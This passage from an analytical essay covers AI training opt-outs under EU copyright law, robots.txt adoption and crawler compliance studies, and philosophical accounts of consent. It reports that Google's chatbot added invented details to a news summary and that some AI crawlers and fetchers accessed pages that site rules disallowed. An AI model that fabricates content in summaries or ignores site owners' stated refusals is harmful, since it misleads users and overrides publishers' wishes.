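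But if "typically" means that a reservation counts only when ordinary scraping software recognises it, the people who write that software help decide which reservations are valid. They can keep a signal from counting by not supporting it. TDMRep, a formal signal designed for Article 4, would have let BoligPortal reserve mining without turning away search engines, but even it could fail this test because it isn't clear how many scrapers look for it. The Hamburg court asked what technology could do at the time, which is fairer to publishers because a developer can't change the answer by using old software.

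### Whether language models make prose machine-readable

Software that can interpret ordinary sentences is now cheap and common. Huang and colleagues used language models to find disguised email addresses on thousands of university homepages, which is probably harder than deciding whether a policy forbids data mining. A developer would also need to read the terms only once per site, however many pages it scraped. If machine-readable means that a machine can interpret text and act on it, BoligPortal's policy would seem to qualify today.

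Recital 18 supports this view by naming terms and conditions as an example of machine-readable means. It isn't conclusive, since a recital can't override the article it explains, and "terms and conditions" might mean terms in a coded form. The EU's AI Act is probably stronger support, because it requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for identifying and complying with Article 4 reservations, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". Those technologies plausibly include language models, and it would be strange for a company that sells them to argue otherwise.

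González Otero, a lawyer at the Spanish firm Garrigues, argues that a refusal written in prose still shouldn't count. Language models interpret text probabilistically, so she thinks nobody could verify that a developer had complied, and two developers might read the same sentence differently. She also thinks case-by-case interpretation doesn't suit mining on this scale and would leave developers and rightsholders unsure of their legal position.

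The objection about scale is weaker than it was. The objection about errors is serious, but those errors have to be compared with the errors that come from ignoring prose. If each of the 3.4 million sites in Lawenda's crawl had written terms and a model misread 2% of them, it would get 68,000 sites wrong. A developer who ignored prose would misjudge every site that had refused only in prose. A developer could also record the terms it found, the model it used and the answer it got, so that an auditor could check the decision later.

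Vague terms are a harder problem, and better models won't solve it. In Lee and colleagues' sample, most of the terms that prohibited scraping didn't mention AI. Even a model that interprets "no automated access" correctly may be unable to determine whether the publisher meant to reserve TDM, because the publisher may never have thought about it. The Directive requires an express reservation. Prose terms therefore have the strongest claim to count as one when they name data mining, as BoligPortal's policy does, and the weakest when they only ban bots in general.

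A publisher who can add a robots.txt rule has no reason to rely on prose alone, but a rule added now comes too late for copies that developers made years ago.

### Advocate General Szpunar's opinion

The EU's Court of Justice could settle the question for every member state, and its first case about generative AI is *Like Company v. Google*. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar gave the judges an independent proposal for deciding it. Judges often follow such proposals but don't have to. They are now deliberating, and Digital Policy Alert lists no judgment.

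Like Company owns several Hungarian websites, including a free one about Lake Balaton that earns money from advertising. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the chatbot added a special pool, its measurements and public criticism of the project, none of which were in the article. Like Company claims that Google used its articles both to train Gemini's models and to answer users between June 2023 and May 2024.

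The publisher is suing under a separate right that the Directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not under copyright in the articles. The teacher couldn't use that right, because it protects newspapers, magazines and similar regularly updated publications. She would have to rely on ordinary copyright, but Article 4 limits both rights in the same way.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) treats the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained on Like Company's articles and because training isn't an "online use" of a press publication. Szpunar answers them anyway, but warns that some of his views are provisional, "reserving the right to refine" them "in future cases". His answers on training carry less weight than the rest of his advice, and the Court could decide the case without mentioning them.

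Szpunar's provisional answer is that training involves copying protected works and that Article 4 generally permits this. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, he says developers must not collect from plainly illegal sources such as pirate libraries or get round technical protection, and must respect reservations of rights. Cornelißen reports that Szpunar calls robots.txt a common way of making a reservation and specifically mentions Google-Extended, Google's opt-out for Gemini. Terms of use could also be enough if current crawlers reliably understand them.

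That last condition falls between the two Danish rulings. Unlike the first Hamburg appeal's result for 2021, it allows a refusal written in prose in principle, but whether the refusal counts depends on evidence about crawlers that no court has yet examined. A language model would normally read the text only after the crawler had stored it. Prose will therefore fail for years if "current crawlers" means only the fetching program, but a clear sentence may already be enough if the term covers everything a developer runs before training.

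The opinion also deals with how a publisher could find out whether a developer had respected her reservation. Cornelißen says that Szpunar refers here to the AI Act, which requires providers of large models to publish a summary of their training data. This would help a newspaper more than it would help the teacher. In the European Commission's template for the summary, providers list the domains that supplied the most content, generally the top 10%, so a homepage with one essay would be very unlikely to appear.

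### Leaving a page open to chatbots

Szpunar's advice mainly concerns grounding, which he does regard as an online use. A chatbot provider may freely repeat the facts in an article. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the use can be unlawful if the provider gets round an effective technical measure, such as a paywall, to reach the article, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Rijo reports that the dolphin summary probably fails the second test, and Like Company's site had no paywall.

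American courts treat paywalls similarly, but they differ on mere notices. Ziff Davis lost its circumvention claim because robots.txt doesn't block anything. In Europe, a rightsholder can use robots.txt to take a work out of the exception without blocking access, as long as the objection is in the right form.

Google also argued that publishers who leave their articles open implicitly agree to chatbots using them. This resembles the argument that won *Field v. Google* in Nevada, but Szpunar rejects it. *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (Schrepel, 2026) quotes his main reason. The bots that collect pages for chatbots aren't fundamentally different from those that index pages for search, and Google uses the same bots for both. A publisher who blocked them through robots.txt might therefore damage its position in search results. The tag that Field left out carried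 no such risk, so his silence was better evidence of agreement.

Google would answer that Google-Extended has given publishers an easy way to object since September 2023, partway through the period Like Company is suing over. For later uses of Gemini, this weakens Szpunar's reason. It doesn't help Google with the AI answers in Search, because Google-Extended doesn't cover them. Rijo notes that this includes AI Mode, a chatbot-style version of Search.

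Szpunar took a compatible position on 19 November in another case, about a Belgian law on payments to press publishers. He considers an online service's reuse of an article already published online to be a separate act that falls under the publisher's exclusive right. The publisher must remain able to refuse the use or allow it free of charge, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026). On this view, making an article openly available to readers doesn't by itself settle what a service may do with the text afterwards.

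Schrepel, who reviewed the opinion from a competition law perspective, thinks Szpunar didn't follow his own reasoning far enough. A few points after explaining that blocking bots can hurt a publisher in search, Szpunar says that the power to block leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position". Schrepel replies that a publisher who blocks Google may lose the source of most of its readers, while Google can ground its answers in another article. He counts 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced, and notes that it cites none of the five competition authorities that have studied dealings between Google and the press.

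His criticism seems sound for search and grounding, and it also affects how to interpret the absence of a reservation under Article 4. The law treats a site without one as available for training. But if some owners leave their sites open because they fear losing search traffic, the absence of a reservation is poor evidence that they don't mind. A developer who relies on that absence acts lawfully but can't claim that the owners agreed.

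### The Code of Practice and the search for a list

The AI Act requires developers to respect reservations but doesn't specify which signals qualify. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

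In the copyright chapter, signatories promise not to bypass paywalls or other effective technical measures when they crawl the web, and to avoid sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent large-scale infringers. They also promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, as the IETF specified it in 2022. They must name a contact for rightsholders and accept complaints.

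Signatories will follow other protocols only if an international or European standards body has adopted them, or if they are technically workable, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed through discussions at EU level. A "noai" tag currently meets neither condition. IPTC's photo metadata has a better chance of qualifying, since a recognised industry body maintains it. A paragraph in the terms of service isn't a protocol. The Code doesn't limit rightsholders' freedom to reserve their rights in other appropriate ways, so a court could still accept a signal that the Code leaves out.

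The policy token's status here is uncertain. A company could comply fully with the 2022 specification and still skip the token's group, because no crawler uses that name. The Code also covers later versions of the specification that the IETF shows to be workable, so the token's status would be much stronger if the working group adopted it. The four companies have promised to honour the token in any case, and a court might take that promise as evidence that their systems can read and act on it.

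The Code's robots.txt commitment applies to crawlers that a signatory runs or has others run on its behalf. A developer who downloads Common Crawl's archive doesn't obviously do either. The AI Act's duty is worded more broadly, and Article 4 of the Copyright Directive applies to whoever makes the copy. Signing the Code therefore wouldn't excuse a developer from checking for reservations on text that someone else collected.

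Another provision of the Code, which bears on Schrepel's complaint, encourages signatories that run search engines to ensure that reserving TDM doesn't directly harm a publisher in search results. This would be more useful as an obligation. If publishers could count on it, they could refuse training without worrying about losing readers, and a missing reservation would be better evidence of what they wanted.

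The Commission has also consulted on opt-out protocols, aiming to publish a list that developers and rightsholders generally accept. Common standards still seemed some way off in November 2026, when, according to Cornelißen, Szpunar described them as ideal and on the way. An official list would settle much of the argument over "machine-readable" for anyone who used a signal on it. It would probably also make judges less willing to accept a refusal written in prose, because the publisher could easily have used a listed signal instead.

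González Otero worries that such a list would favour people who run websites. An illustrator whose work circulates through marketplaces, messages and shared folders has no robots.txt file, and she thinks a standard based only on web addresses would protect large publishers well but individual creators badly. She finds signals embedded in the file, such as IPTC's data mining field, more promising for individual creators. These would suit a photograph or a video, but not the teacher's plain-text essay.

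## What crawlers do when a site says no

The Danish appeal court asked which signals scraping software typically recognises, and Szpunar asked which ones current crawlers can reliably interpret. Researchers can partly answer these questions by counting the rules sites publish and recording which crawlers follow them. Nearly all their evidence concerns robots.txt.

### Who refuses

News publishers refuse AI crawlers far more often than most sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news outlets. Among sites with a valid robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Reputable sites named an average of 15.5 AI user agents, and misinformation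 sites named 0.77. Popularity may explain some of the gap, because bigger sites can afford staff to maintain these files. A developer who obeys robots.txt therefore loses access to a lot of careful journalism but very little misinformation.

Of the about 500 publishers in IPTC's monitor, 41.3% bar Common Crawl's CCBot, 38.1% bar GPTBot and 20.0% bar OpenAI's search crawler. Half bar no AI crawler, and a quarter bar more than twenty. Fewer publishers bar less familiar crawlers, such as DeepSeekBot (13.4%) and xAI's Grok (6.3%). Publishers that bar OpenAI but not xAI probably haven't updated their lists, since it seems unlikely that they are happy to supply xAI.

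Young software companies, at the other extreme, rarely bar AI crawlers. On 7 October 2026, Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) read the robots.txt rules of 569 startups backed by Y Combinator for *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*. Eighteen barred a training crawler and three barred an AI search crawler. GPTBot's name appeared in 98 of the files, but only 11 sites barred it from any of the main pages checked, so counting files that mention an AI crawler would greatly overstate refusal. These companies want people to find them. The researchers sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, but they fixed their method before collecting the data.

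The newest count for popular sites in general comes from AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), which checked the 10,000 highest-ranked sites on 25 November 2026. It first reported that 25.2% barred GPTBot, then corrected this to 16.8%. The difference came from 715 sites whose servers had denied requests for robots.txt. AnswerIndex had counted these sites as barring all crawlers, but under the IETF's standard a crawler may treat that response as if the file didn't exist. The corrected figure is the right count of robots.txt rules, but it may understate how many sites are unwilling to be crawled, since denying a request for robots.txt suggests that a site doesn't welcome crawlers.

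| Sites | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable news sites | Bar at least one AI crawler | 60.0% |
| Publishers in IPTC's monitor | Bar GPTBot | 38.1% |
| 10,000 highest-ranked sites | Bar GPTBot | 16.8% |
| Misinformation sites | Bar at least one AI crawler | 9.1% |
| Y Combinator startups | Bar at least one training crawler | 3.2% |

Some surveys count rules that have little to do with AI. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) reports that 12.7% of sites name an AI crawler in a `Disallow` rule and that another 27.2% block all bots through the wildcard. The 27.2% are unlikely to all be complete bans, because Zyte also reports a blanket `Disallow: /` on only 1.4% of sites. The figure may include sites that keep all bots out of an admin folder. Even a complete wildcard ban wouldn't show what the owner thinks about training, which is why Kelley's draft ignores the wildcard.

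Counts of robots.txt rules also miss sites that block crawlers at the server. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* describes an October 2024 test in which researchers visited each of the top 10,000 sites first as an ordinary browser and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. 1,433 sites blocked the crawlers, and only 35 of those also disallowed them in robots.txt.

The formal alternatives to robots.txt are rare. In IPTC's monitor, nine publishers had a tdmrep.json file, three had ai.txt and two had an RSL licence. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* found the "noai" tag on 17 of the top 10,000 sites. Content Signals are more common among the startups, where 26 of the 569 sites have one in robots.txt, though a signal can grant permission as well as refuse it.

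### How refusals spread, and why some disappeared

Almost no site had a rule about AI crawlers before 2023. The best-known record of the change is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), an audit of 14,000 web domains by the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that studies training data. According to *Explaining robots.txt* (Rijo, 2026), the audit estimated that between April 2023 and April 2024, site owners used robots.txt to restrict roughly 5% of the tokens in three major training datasets, and more than 25% of the tokens from the most important domains. The second figure is much higher because the sites that developers valued most were also the quickest to object.

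Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reputable news sites barring at least one AI crawler rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Some of the wider growth in such restrictions comes from service providers. According to Rijo, Cloudflare said in September 2025 that more than 3.8 million domains used its managed robots.txt service. On these domains, as on the Shoptet shops, a vendor may have written the refusal.

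Some publishers have withdrawn their refusals. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 popular sites removed their rules against GPTBot, according to *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. Many belonged to publishers that had announced licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. These companies objected to unpaid training, but their rules were partly a bargaining position, and a developer would have been wrong to read them as a permanent objection to AI.

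A site that blocks AI crawlers may also lose some readers. PPC Land cites research from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A publisher who knows this might allow the crawlers despite disliking AI training as much as a competitor who blocks them.

### What artists know and can change

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* reports a survey of 203 artists. More than 97% wanted a way to stop AI crawlers from reaching their sites, but most had never heard of robots.txt. Of the 38 artists who had a personal website and had heard of the file, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine of the 38 said they had no control over its contents.

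The researchers then looked at 1,182 websites of members of two American artists' associations. More than three quarters used one of eight hosting services. The researchers opened accounts with each to see what a customer could change.

| Host | What the artist can do | Sites barring an AI crawler |
|---|---|---|
| Squarespace | Press a button that bars ten AI user agents | 17% |
| ArtStation | Nothing | None |
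| Wix, paid version | Edit the whole file | None |
| Carbonmade | Nothing, but the host bars GPTBot and CCBot for everyone | All |

Wix gave artists the most control, but none had edited robots.txt, and even the researchers found its settings confusing. On Squarespace the button was easy to use, yet only 49 of 293 artists had pressed it. In the survey, 75% of the artists who had just learned about robots.txt said they would probably adopt it. The survey covered different people, and saying you would change a setting is easier than finding it. Even so, an artist's robots.txt file looks like a poor guide to what the artist wants. Carbonmade customers appear to refuse whatever they think of AI art, and ArtStation customers who object to it cannot refuse through the file.

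The same artists had used informal measures far more. Of the 203, 169 had taken some step in response to AI art, and 71% of those used Glaze, software that alters an image to make it harder for a model to imitate the artist's style. Others posted less work, lowered the resolution of their images, added watermarks or moved to a platform they trusted more. These steps are much better evidence of a person's views on AI than the teacher's "[at]", because the artists took them in response to AI. A developer who checked only for formal signals would miss most of these measures.

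The 71% is probably too high for artists in general. The researchers recruited through artists' networks, and one of the researchers, Shawn Shan, helped create Glaze. An outsider also can't always tell why a picture has a watermark or a low resolution, since photographers used both long before image generators existed.

### Working out a compliance ratio

A compliance ratio is the share of requests that follow a site's rules. Suppose the teacher bars all AI crawlers from her essays, and her server records 1,000 requests from bots over the next month. Of these, 900 come from search engines and other bots the rule doesn't cover. The other 100 come from five AI crawlers, and 15 of those requests are for essays.

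In the same month, 85 of 100 requests from AI crawlers followed the rule (85%), as did 985 of 1,000 requests from all bots (98.5%). If a single crawler made all 15 forbidden requests, four of the five AI crawlers complied (80%). All three figures are correct, so a compliance rate means little unless the reader knows whether it counts requests or crawlers, and which bots it includes.

She also needs to know what each crawler did before she wrote the rule. If a crawler never opens robots.txt and picks pages at random, and 5% of its requests are for essays, it would score 95% on a rule that bars it from the essays. If she then barred it from the whole site and it carried on as before, its score would fall to zero.

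Mehri and colleagues cite a controlled study by Kim and colleagues, who varied the robots.txt files on their own servers and measured how often bots that identified themselves fetched and obeyed them. Compliance differed between types of bot and fell as the rules became stricter. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, summarising the same study, describe the compliance of AI bots as moderate. As the imaginary crawler shows, compliance can fall somewhat without any bot being programmed to disobey, because a stricter rule forbids more of what a careless bot would do anyway. Either way, the result is bad for publishers who object to everything, because they write the strictest rules and bots break those most.

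### Tests on the researchers' own sites

The crawler test in *Somesite I Used To Crawl* was simpler, classifying each crawler as compliant or not without calculating a ratio. The researchers built two small websites, one that barred every crawler through the wildcard and one that barred the AI crawlers by name. They linked to both sites from pages they controlled and monitored which crawlers visited from September 2024 to March 2025.

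Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven obeyed robots.txt, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot, CCBot and Meta's training crawler. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, fetched robots.txt but downloaded the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without fetching robots.txt, although nobody on the team had prompted the visit.

In November 2024 the team also asked AI assistants to fetch pages from the two sites. The built-in assistants from OpenAI and Meta checked robots.txt and did not fetch the pages. The team then tried apps from ChatGPT's app store that retrieve pages through other companies' software, and identified 23 separate crawlers behind them. One crawler obeyed robots.txt, 20 never requested it, one usually didn't request it, and one tried to but had a bug.

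Most of the big companies' training crawlers obeyed the file, while small developers' page fetchers mostly ignored it. The test was easy, though, because its two new websites had only a little text and a few pictures, which offer a developer almost nothing. A company tempted to break the rules would be more likely to do so on a newspaper's site.

In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues found worse compliance by OpenAI's page fetcher, ChatGPT-User. They chose five websites that publish information in real time and bar AI page fetchers, and found clear cases of ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot using current material from them. On their own server, they saw ChatGPT-User open addresses that robots.txt disallowed, although OpenAI's documentation said at the time that the program honoured the file. The two studies could both be right if OpenAI changed the software between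 tests or if the software behaved differently in different parts of ChatGPT.

### Figures from companies with something to sell

The most widely quoted measurements come from TollBit, whose latest report is *State of the Bots* (2026). TollBit charges AI companies for access to publishers' pages and sells a "bot paywall," which publishers are more likely to buy if they believe that robots.txt has failed.

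TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) put the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt at 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025, about four times an earlier figure. Digiday reports a TollBit figure of roughly 30% for the last quarter. But according to TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn*, TollBit's data also show that training crawls fell by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters, while visits by bots that fetch material for answers rose by around 33%. Some of the growth in bypassing may therefore come from these fetching bots and not from training crawlers bypassing robots.txt more often.

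The figures for the first half of 2026 mainly cover page fetchers. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reports that about 15% of the fetchers TollBit identified on European sites reached disallowed addresses. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and YouBot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that named them. PPC Land cautions that a bot can't break a rule against it if no site has named it. Only 9% of European sites bar Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America, so a low count of bypasses for a newer fetcher may only mean that few people have heard of it.

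TollBit also says that bots ignored the median European site's rules nearly three times as often as the median North American site's. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* notes that only 456 of TollBit's 3,906 publishers are European and that TollBit's customer mix may affect the results. Cloudflare and the security company DataDome don't see the same regional gap in the amount of scraping, but neither comparison measures whether bots obey robots.txt.

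By contrast, Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* reports that bots follow robots.txt 98.5% of the time, based on more than 5,000 websites. Known Agents sells a service that writes robots.txt files for its customers, so it benefits if people think the file works. The 98.5% figure covers all bots, and only 28% of the bot traffic on those sites is related to AI. In the teacher's imaginary log, 98.5% for all bots and 85% for AI crawlers were both accurate, so the two companies' numbers may not conflict as much as they seem to. I wouldn't rely on either number to measure how training crawlers behave.

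The evidence against Bytespider is more consistent, since it broke the rules in the academic test and again in TollBit's data more than a year later. But ByteDance hadn't published the network addresses it crawls from, so nobody outside the company could completely rule out impostors.

### Why few requests for robots.txt prove little

Abu-Fadel reports figures from ScalePost, an AI visibility company, on crawlers belonging to Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Over 30 days, these crawlers made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties, and only 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt. This low share does not necessarily mean that the crawlers rarely check the rules.

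Crawlers don't need to check robots.txt before every page. The IETF's standard lets them keep a copy for up to 24 hours, so one request a day for each site is normally enough. If each of the four companies ran three crawlers, and each crawler read the file once a day at 50 properties, they would make 4 × 3 × 50 × 30, or 18,000, requests over 30 days. ScalePost's 0.15% of a billion is 1.5 million, more than eighty times as many. If every property had ten subdomains with their own files, the crawlers would need 180,000 requests, still far below 1.5 million.

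The percentage is small because the crawlers fetch so many pages. If an obedient crawler took 10,000 pages a day from a newspaper and read robots.txt once, that file would account for about 0.01% of its requests. ScalePost's figure doesn't prove obedience either. One company could have made most of the 1.5 million requests while another never requested the file, and a crawler can read the rules and break them, as Bytespider did.

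A crawler that follows a site's rules can also appear to break them because it is using a stored copy. If the teacher bars GPTBot at noon on Monday and it fetches an essay at nine on Tuesday morning, it may still be using Monday morning's file. A researcher who changes the rules for an experiment has to exclude the first day or account for the delay in some other way.

### The limits of server logs

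A server log usually records the time of a request, the address it came from, the page requested and the name the visitor gave. Any visitor can give a false name, such as GPTBot, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues note that Kim and colleagues traced some of the noncompliance they saw to this kind of spoofing. Researchers can check a name by comparing the visitor's network address with the list its supposed owner publishes. But when *Somesite I Used To Crawl* appeared, several owners, including Anthropic, published no list, so the paper's team had to search for other people's reports of the same addresses.

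Spoofing makes honest companies look worse than they are. Crawlers that pose as ordinary browsers make compliance look better than it is, because they are counted as human visitors and don't lower any company's compliance ratio. Digiday reports that many scrapers can't be told apart from people. Every figure in this section therefore comes mostly from bots that identified themselves, which probably behave better than the rest.

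OpenAI and Perplexity say that robots.txt may not apply when a page fetcher visits at a user's request, while Anthropic says that its fetcher respects the file. TollBit counts any request to a disallowed address as a bypass, whatever the operator's policy. Its total fairly reflects what publishers asked for, but it is a poor measure of how often training crawlers disobey. If someone asks ChatGPT to summarise the teacher's essay, ChatGPT fetches the page to ground its answer, and the text may never reach a training dataset.

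A bot's name doesn't always show what its owner will do with a page. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* reports that Meta used the same two names for training crawls and for fetches that users had requested. According to PPC Land, OpenAI says it may use a single visit for both search and training if a site allows both crawlers. The site's server log doesn't record what happens to a page after it is sent.

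Cui and colleagues tried to get past this limit by checking whether models could reproduce 2,622 sentences from websites that barred AI crawlers. Closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, had memorised 382, and open models had memorised 93. For some news sites, the models' output was almost identical to the original article.

The researchers treat this as a sign that developers broke the rules. It is good evidence that restricted text reached the models, but it doesn't show how. A developer may have collected the article before the publisher objected, or found it on another site that had copied it. Common Crawl is another likely route. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a site's rules for an AI company's own crawler conflicted with its rules for CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. They also found pages from domains that explicitly restrict AI training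 in FineWeb, a popular training dataset built from Common Crawl. A developer whose crawler always obeyed the publisher's rules could therefore still have trained on the publisher's work.

### Tests of informal signals

None of these experiments tested an informal signal. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* counts "noai" tags but doesn't report whether anyone obeys them. Cui and colleagues compared the written policies of 98 domains with their robots.txt files, which tests whether publishers are consistent rather than what crawlers do.

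It is also much harder to test whether crawlers obey informal signals. With robots.txt, the crawler's next request shows whether it obeyed. A watermark, footer notice or disguised address is part of the page, so software can detect it only after the crawler has fetched the page. The server's log then looks the same whether the developer discards the page or trains on it.

A researcher would have to look at the training data or the finished model. They could publish pairs of similar pages containing invented facts, with a plain sentence against AI training on one page of each pair, and later test new models on both. BoligPortal used invented advertisements in much the same way to catch ReData. The pages would need to be numerous and distinctive enough for a model to memorize, and a null result would be hard to interpret because models don't retain most of their training data.

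Researchers can look up which pages an open dataset contains. Lee and colleagues came closest to doing this with CommonPool, where many of the images came from hosts whose terms prohibit scraping. The published filters for *Olmo 3*'s web text don't check for written objections. These two cases suggest that prose notices made no difference to collection for these datasets, but they can't show what companies with unpublished datasets do.

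## Arguments for and against reading an ambiguous signal as refusal

Even if a test showed that developers ignore the teacher's "[at]", whether they wrong her by doing so would still depend on what it takes to give or refuse permission. Philosophers disagree about this, which helps explain why people can reach opposite conclusions about the same web page.

### Consent as an attitude or an act

If Ana lets Ben borrow her car, he no longer wrongs her by taking it. *Defective Normative Powers* (Renzo, 2022) describes two main views of what Ana must do to consent. On the mental-state view, she consents as soon as she forms the right attitude, such as deciding to waive her claim that Ben leave the car alone, and telling him only informs him that she has consented. On the behavioural view, she must also communicate her decision, or at least try to.

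The philosopher Tom Dougherty has defended the behavioural view by comparing consent to promising, which requires communication. *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, by Alexander, Hurd and Westen, accepts his point about promises but denies that consent works the same way.

On the mental-state view, anything on a web page is only evidence of what the publisher wants, so even a weak clue could matter. On the behavioural view, a developer should ask what publishers and crawler operators generally take a sign to mean. On either view, the teacher's contact line is neither consent to AI training nor a refusal of it. Whatever she thinks of AI now, she had no opinion about training when she typed the brackets, and readers would assume they were there to prevent spam.

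Renzo proposes a third view, that full consent also requires the recipient to be responsive to the other person's attitude. He imagines watching on a security camera as his estranged son takes money from his car, and silently deciding to allow it. The son isn't stealing, but he has only defective consent and may still owe his father an apology or an explanation. On this view, a developer who copies every page without checking has at best defective consent, even from publishers who are happy for it to use their work.

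### When silence counts

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, asks whether people consent to a government by living under it. He starts with a clear case of tacit consent, in which a chairman tells his board that he is moving next week's meeting to Tuesday, asks for objections, and hears none. Simmons then sets five conditions that silence must meet to count as consent.

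| Simmons's condition | A publisher with no AI opt-out |
|---|---|
| She knows that the situation calls for her consent | Usually not met, since nobody asked her and her pages may be older than AI training |
| She has a reasonable period in which to object and knows how | Often not met, since many people have never heard of the tools |
| She knows when that period ends | Not met, unless a developer announces when it will fix its training data |
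| Objecting is reasonably easy | Depends on her skills and on what her host lets her change |
| Objecting won't cost her dearly | Usually met, but doubtful if she depends on search traffic |

Simmons's last two conditions are fairly easy to meet. Silence wouldn't count as consent if board members could object only by doing a back handspring, or if the chairman would have them imprisoned for objecting. But a member who keeps quiet because he is nervous about talking to the chairman has still consented. So a newspaper with its own web team can't argue that robots.txt is too hard to edit for its silence to count as consent.

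The fifth condition resembles Advocate General Szpunar's reason for rejecting implied consent in the Gemini case, which Schrepel quotes. Szpunar reasoned that a site that blocks Google's bots may suffer in search results. By Simmons's standard, though, the harm has to be extreme, and losing a few per cent of a site's visitors probably isn't extreme unless the publisher was already close to failing.

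The earlier conditions are a bigger problem for developers. John Locke thought that people tacitly consent to a government merely by owning land in its territory or travelling on its roads. Simmons objects that people would then be consenting whatever they intended. The same objection applies to the idea that anyone who publishes on the open web agrees to scraping. In *The Great Scrape*, the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog point out that scrapers give people no notice and no opportunity to object.

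This argument shows that a publisher's silence isn't consent, but not that silence is a refusal or that developers need consent at all. It does limit how strict developers can be about the form of an objection. If they never asked for objections, they can hardly reject one for being informal. Publishers who wrote plain-language notices before any AI opt-out existed therefore deserve leniency.

### How far a refusal reaches

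Consent to one act doesn't extend to every related act. *The Scope of Consent*, a survey of the question, gives the example of a woman who lets a man into her home. She hasn't let anyone else in or allowed him to kiss her. Anything she didn't permit is still forbidden, because it was forbidden before she let him in.

Under an opt-out rule, a use is allowed unless the publisher refuses it. If the teacher's brackets count as a refusal of address harvesting only, AI training on her essay is still allowed.

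Dougherty's account of consent in his book *The Scope of Consent* is useful for unclear cases. Woodard illustrates it with an invitation in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*. She tells a friend to bring his dog to her summer house, believing it is a golden retriever when it is a Labrador. He may still bring the Labrador, because the public meaning of her words matters more than what she was picturing. By the same reasoning, if a site owner barred all robots in 2009 with only search engines in mind, the rule she published would also cover GPTBot.

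Dougherty's due diligence principle says that a person's consent covers an action if the evidence sufficiently supports interpreting the consent as covering it. The evidence includes anything the other party had a duty to find out, and that duty grows with the stakes. Sometimes the other party can simply ask. The principle is about consent that someone has given, so using it to interpret refusals is an extension, but a natural one.

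Woodard objects that the principle is very demanding, since people would have to weigh conventions, context, past dealings and personality, and might still disagree about the result. Her objection is much stronger for a developer with billions of pages. Asking for permission is also awkward, because a developer who extracted millions of disguised addresses to email their owners would be doing exactly what the disguises were meant to prevent.

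Paywalls raise a different question about scope. In *Conditional Consent*, Chadha distinguishes two ways to attach conditions to consent. A person can limit what she permits, or she can set a condition that must be met before she permits anything. A subscription usually does both, since a reader has no permission until he pays and then has permission only to read. A developer that gets around the paywall has no permission, while one that subscribes in order to train on the archive has probably gone beyond the permission it paid for.

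### The norms that travel with information

Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, what the publisher signalled matters less. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argued that information should move in ways that suit the setting people shared it in. Patients expect a doctor to discuss their symptoms with a specialist but not with their employer, and they don't have to say so first.

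*Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (2015) divides such norms into three parts: the people involved, the type of information, and the terms on which it moves, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. For example, a credit bureau sends a bank a mortgage applicant's credit report on the condition that the applicant has signed a waiver. Personal control is one transmission principle, and others include confidentiality, sale and legal compulsion.

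The teacher gives readers her address in the contact line on the understanding that they may write to her. If a developer trains on the line, the address goes to a company, and possibly to anyone who later uses its model. This would break that understanding even if she hadn't disguised the address with brackets, which only make the existing norm easier to see.

Nissenbaum's theory concerns personal information, so it has little relevance to most of the essay, which is about teaching. It is more relevant to the former pupil the essay describes. He has no way to send a signal, so a theory based on signals would not account for him.

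Developers might reply that scraping is normal on the web. Nissenbaum anticipates this kind of argument. She uses "context" to mean a part of social life, such as education, medicine or friendship, and refuses to count a technology or a business model as one, because companies could then set the norms by which others judge them. In Nixon Peabody's *Professor Hartzog on web scraping, AI and privacy* (2024), Hartzog makes the related point that people often share things with some people but not everyone, and that something can be publicly available without being widely known.

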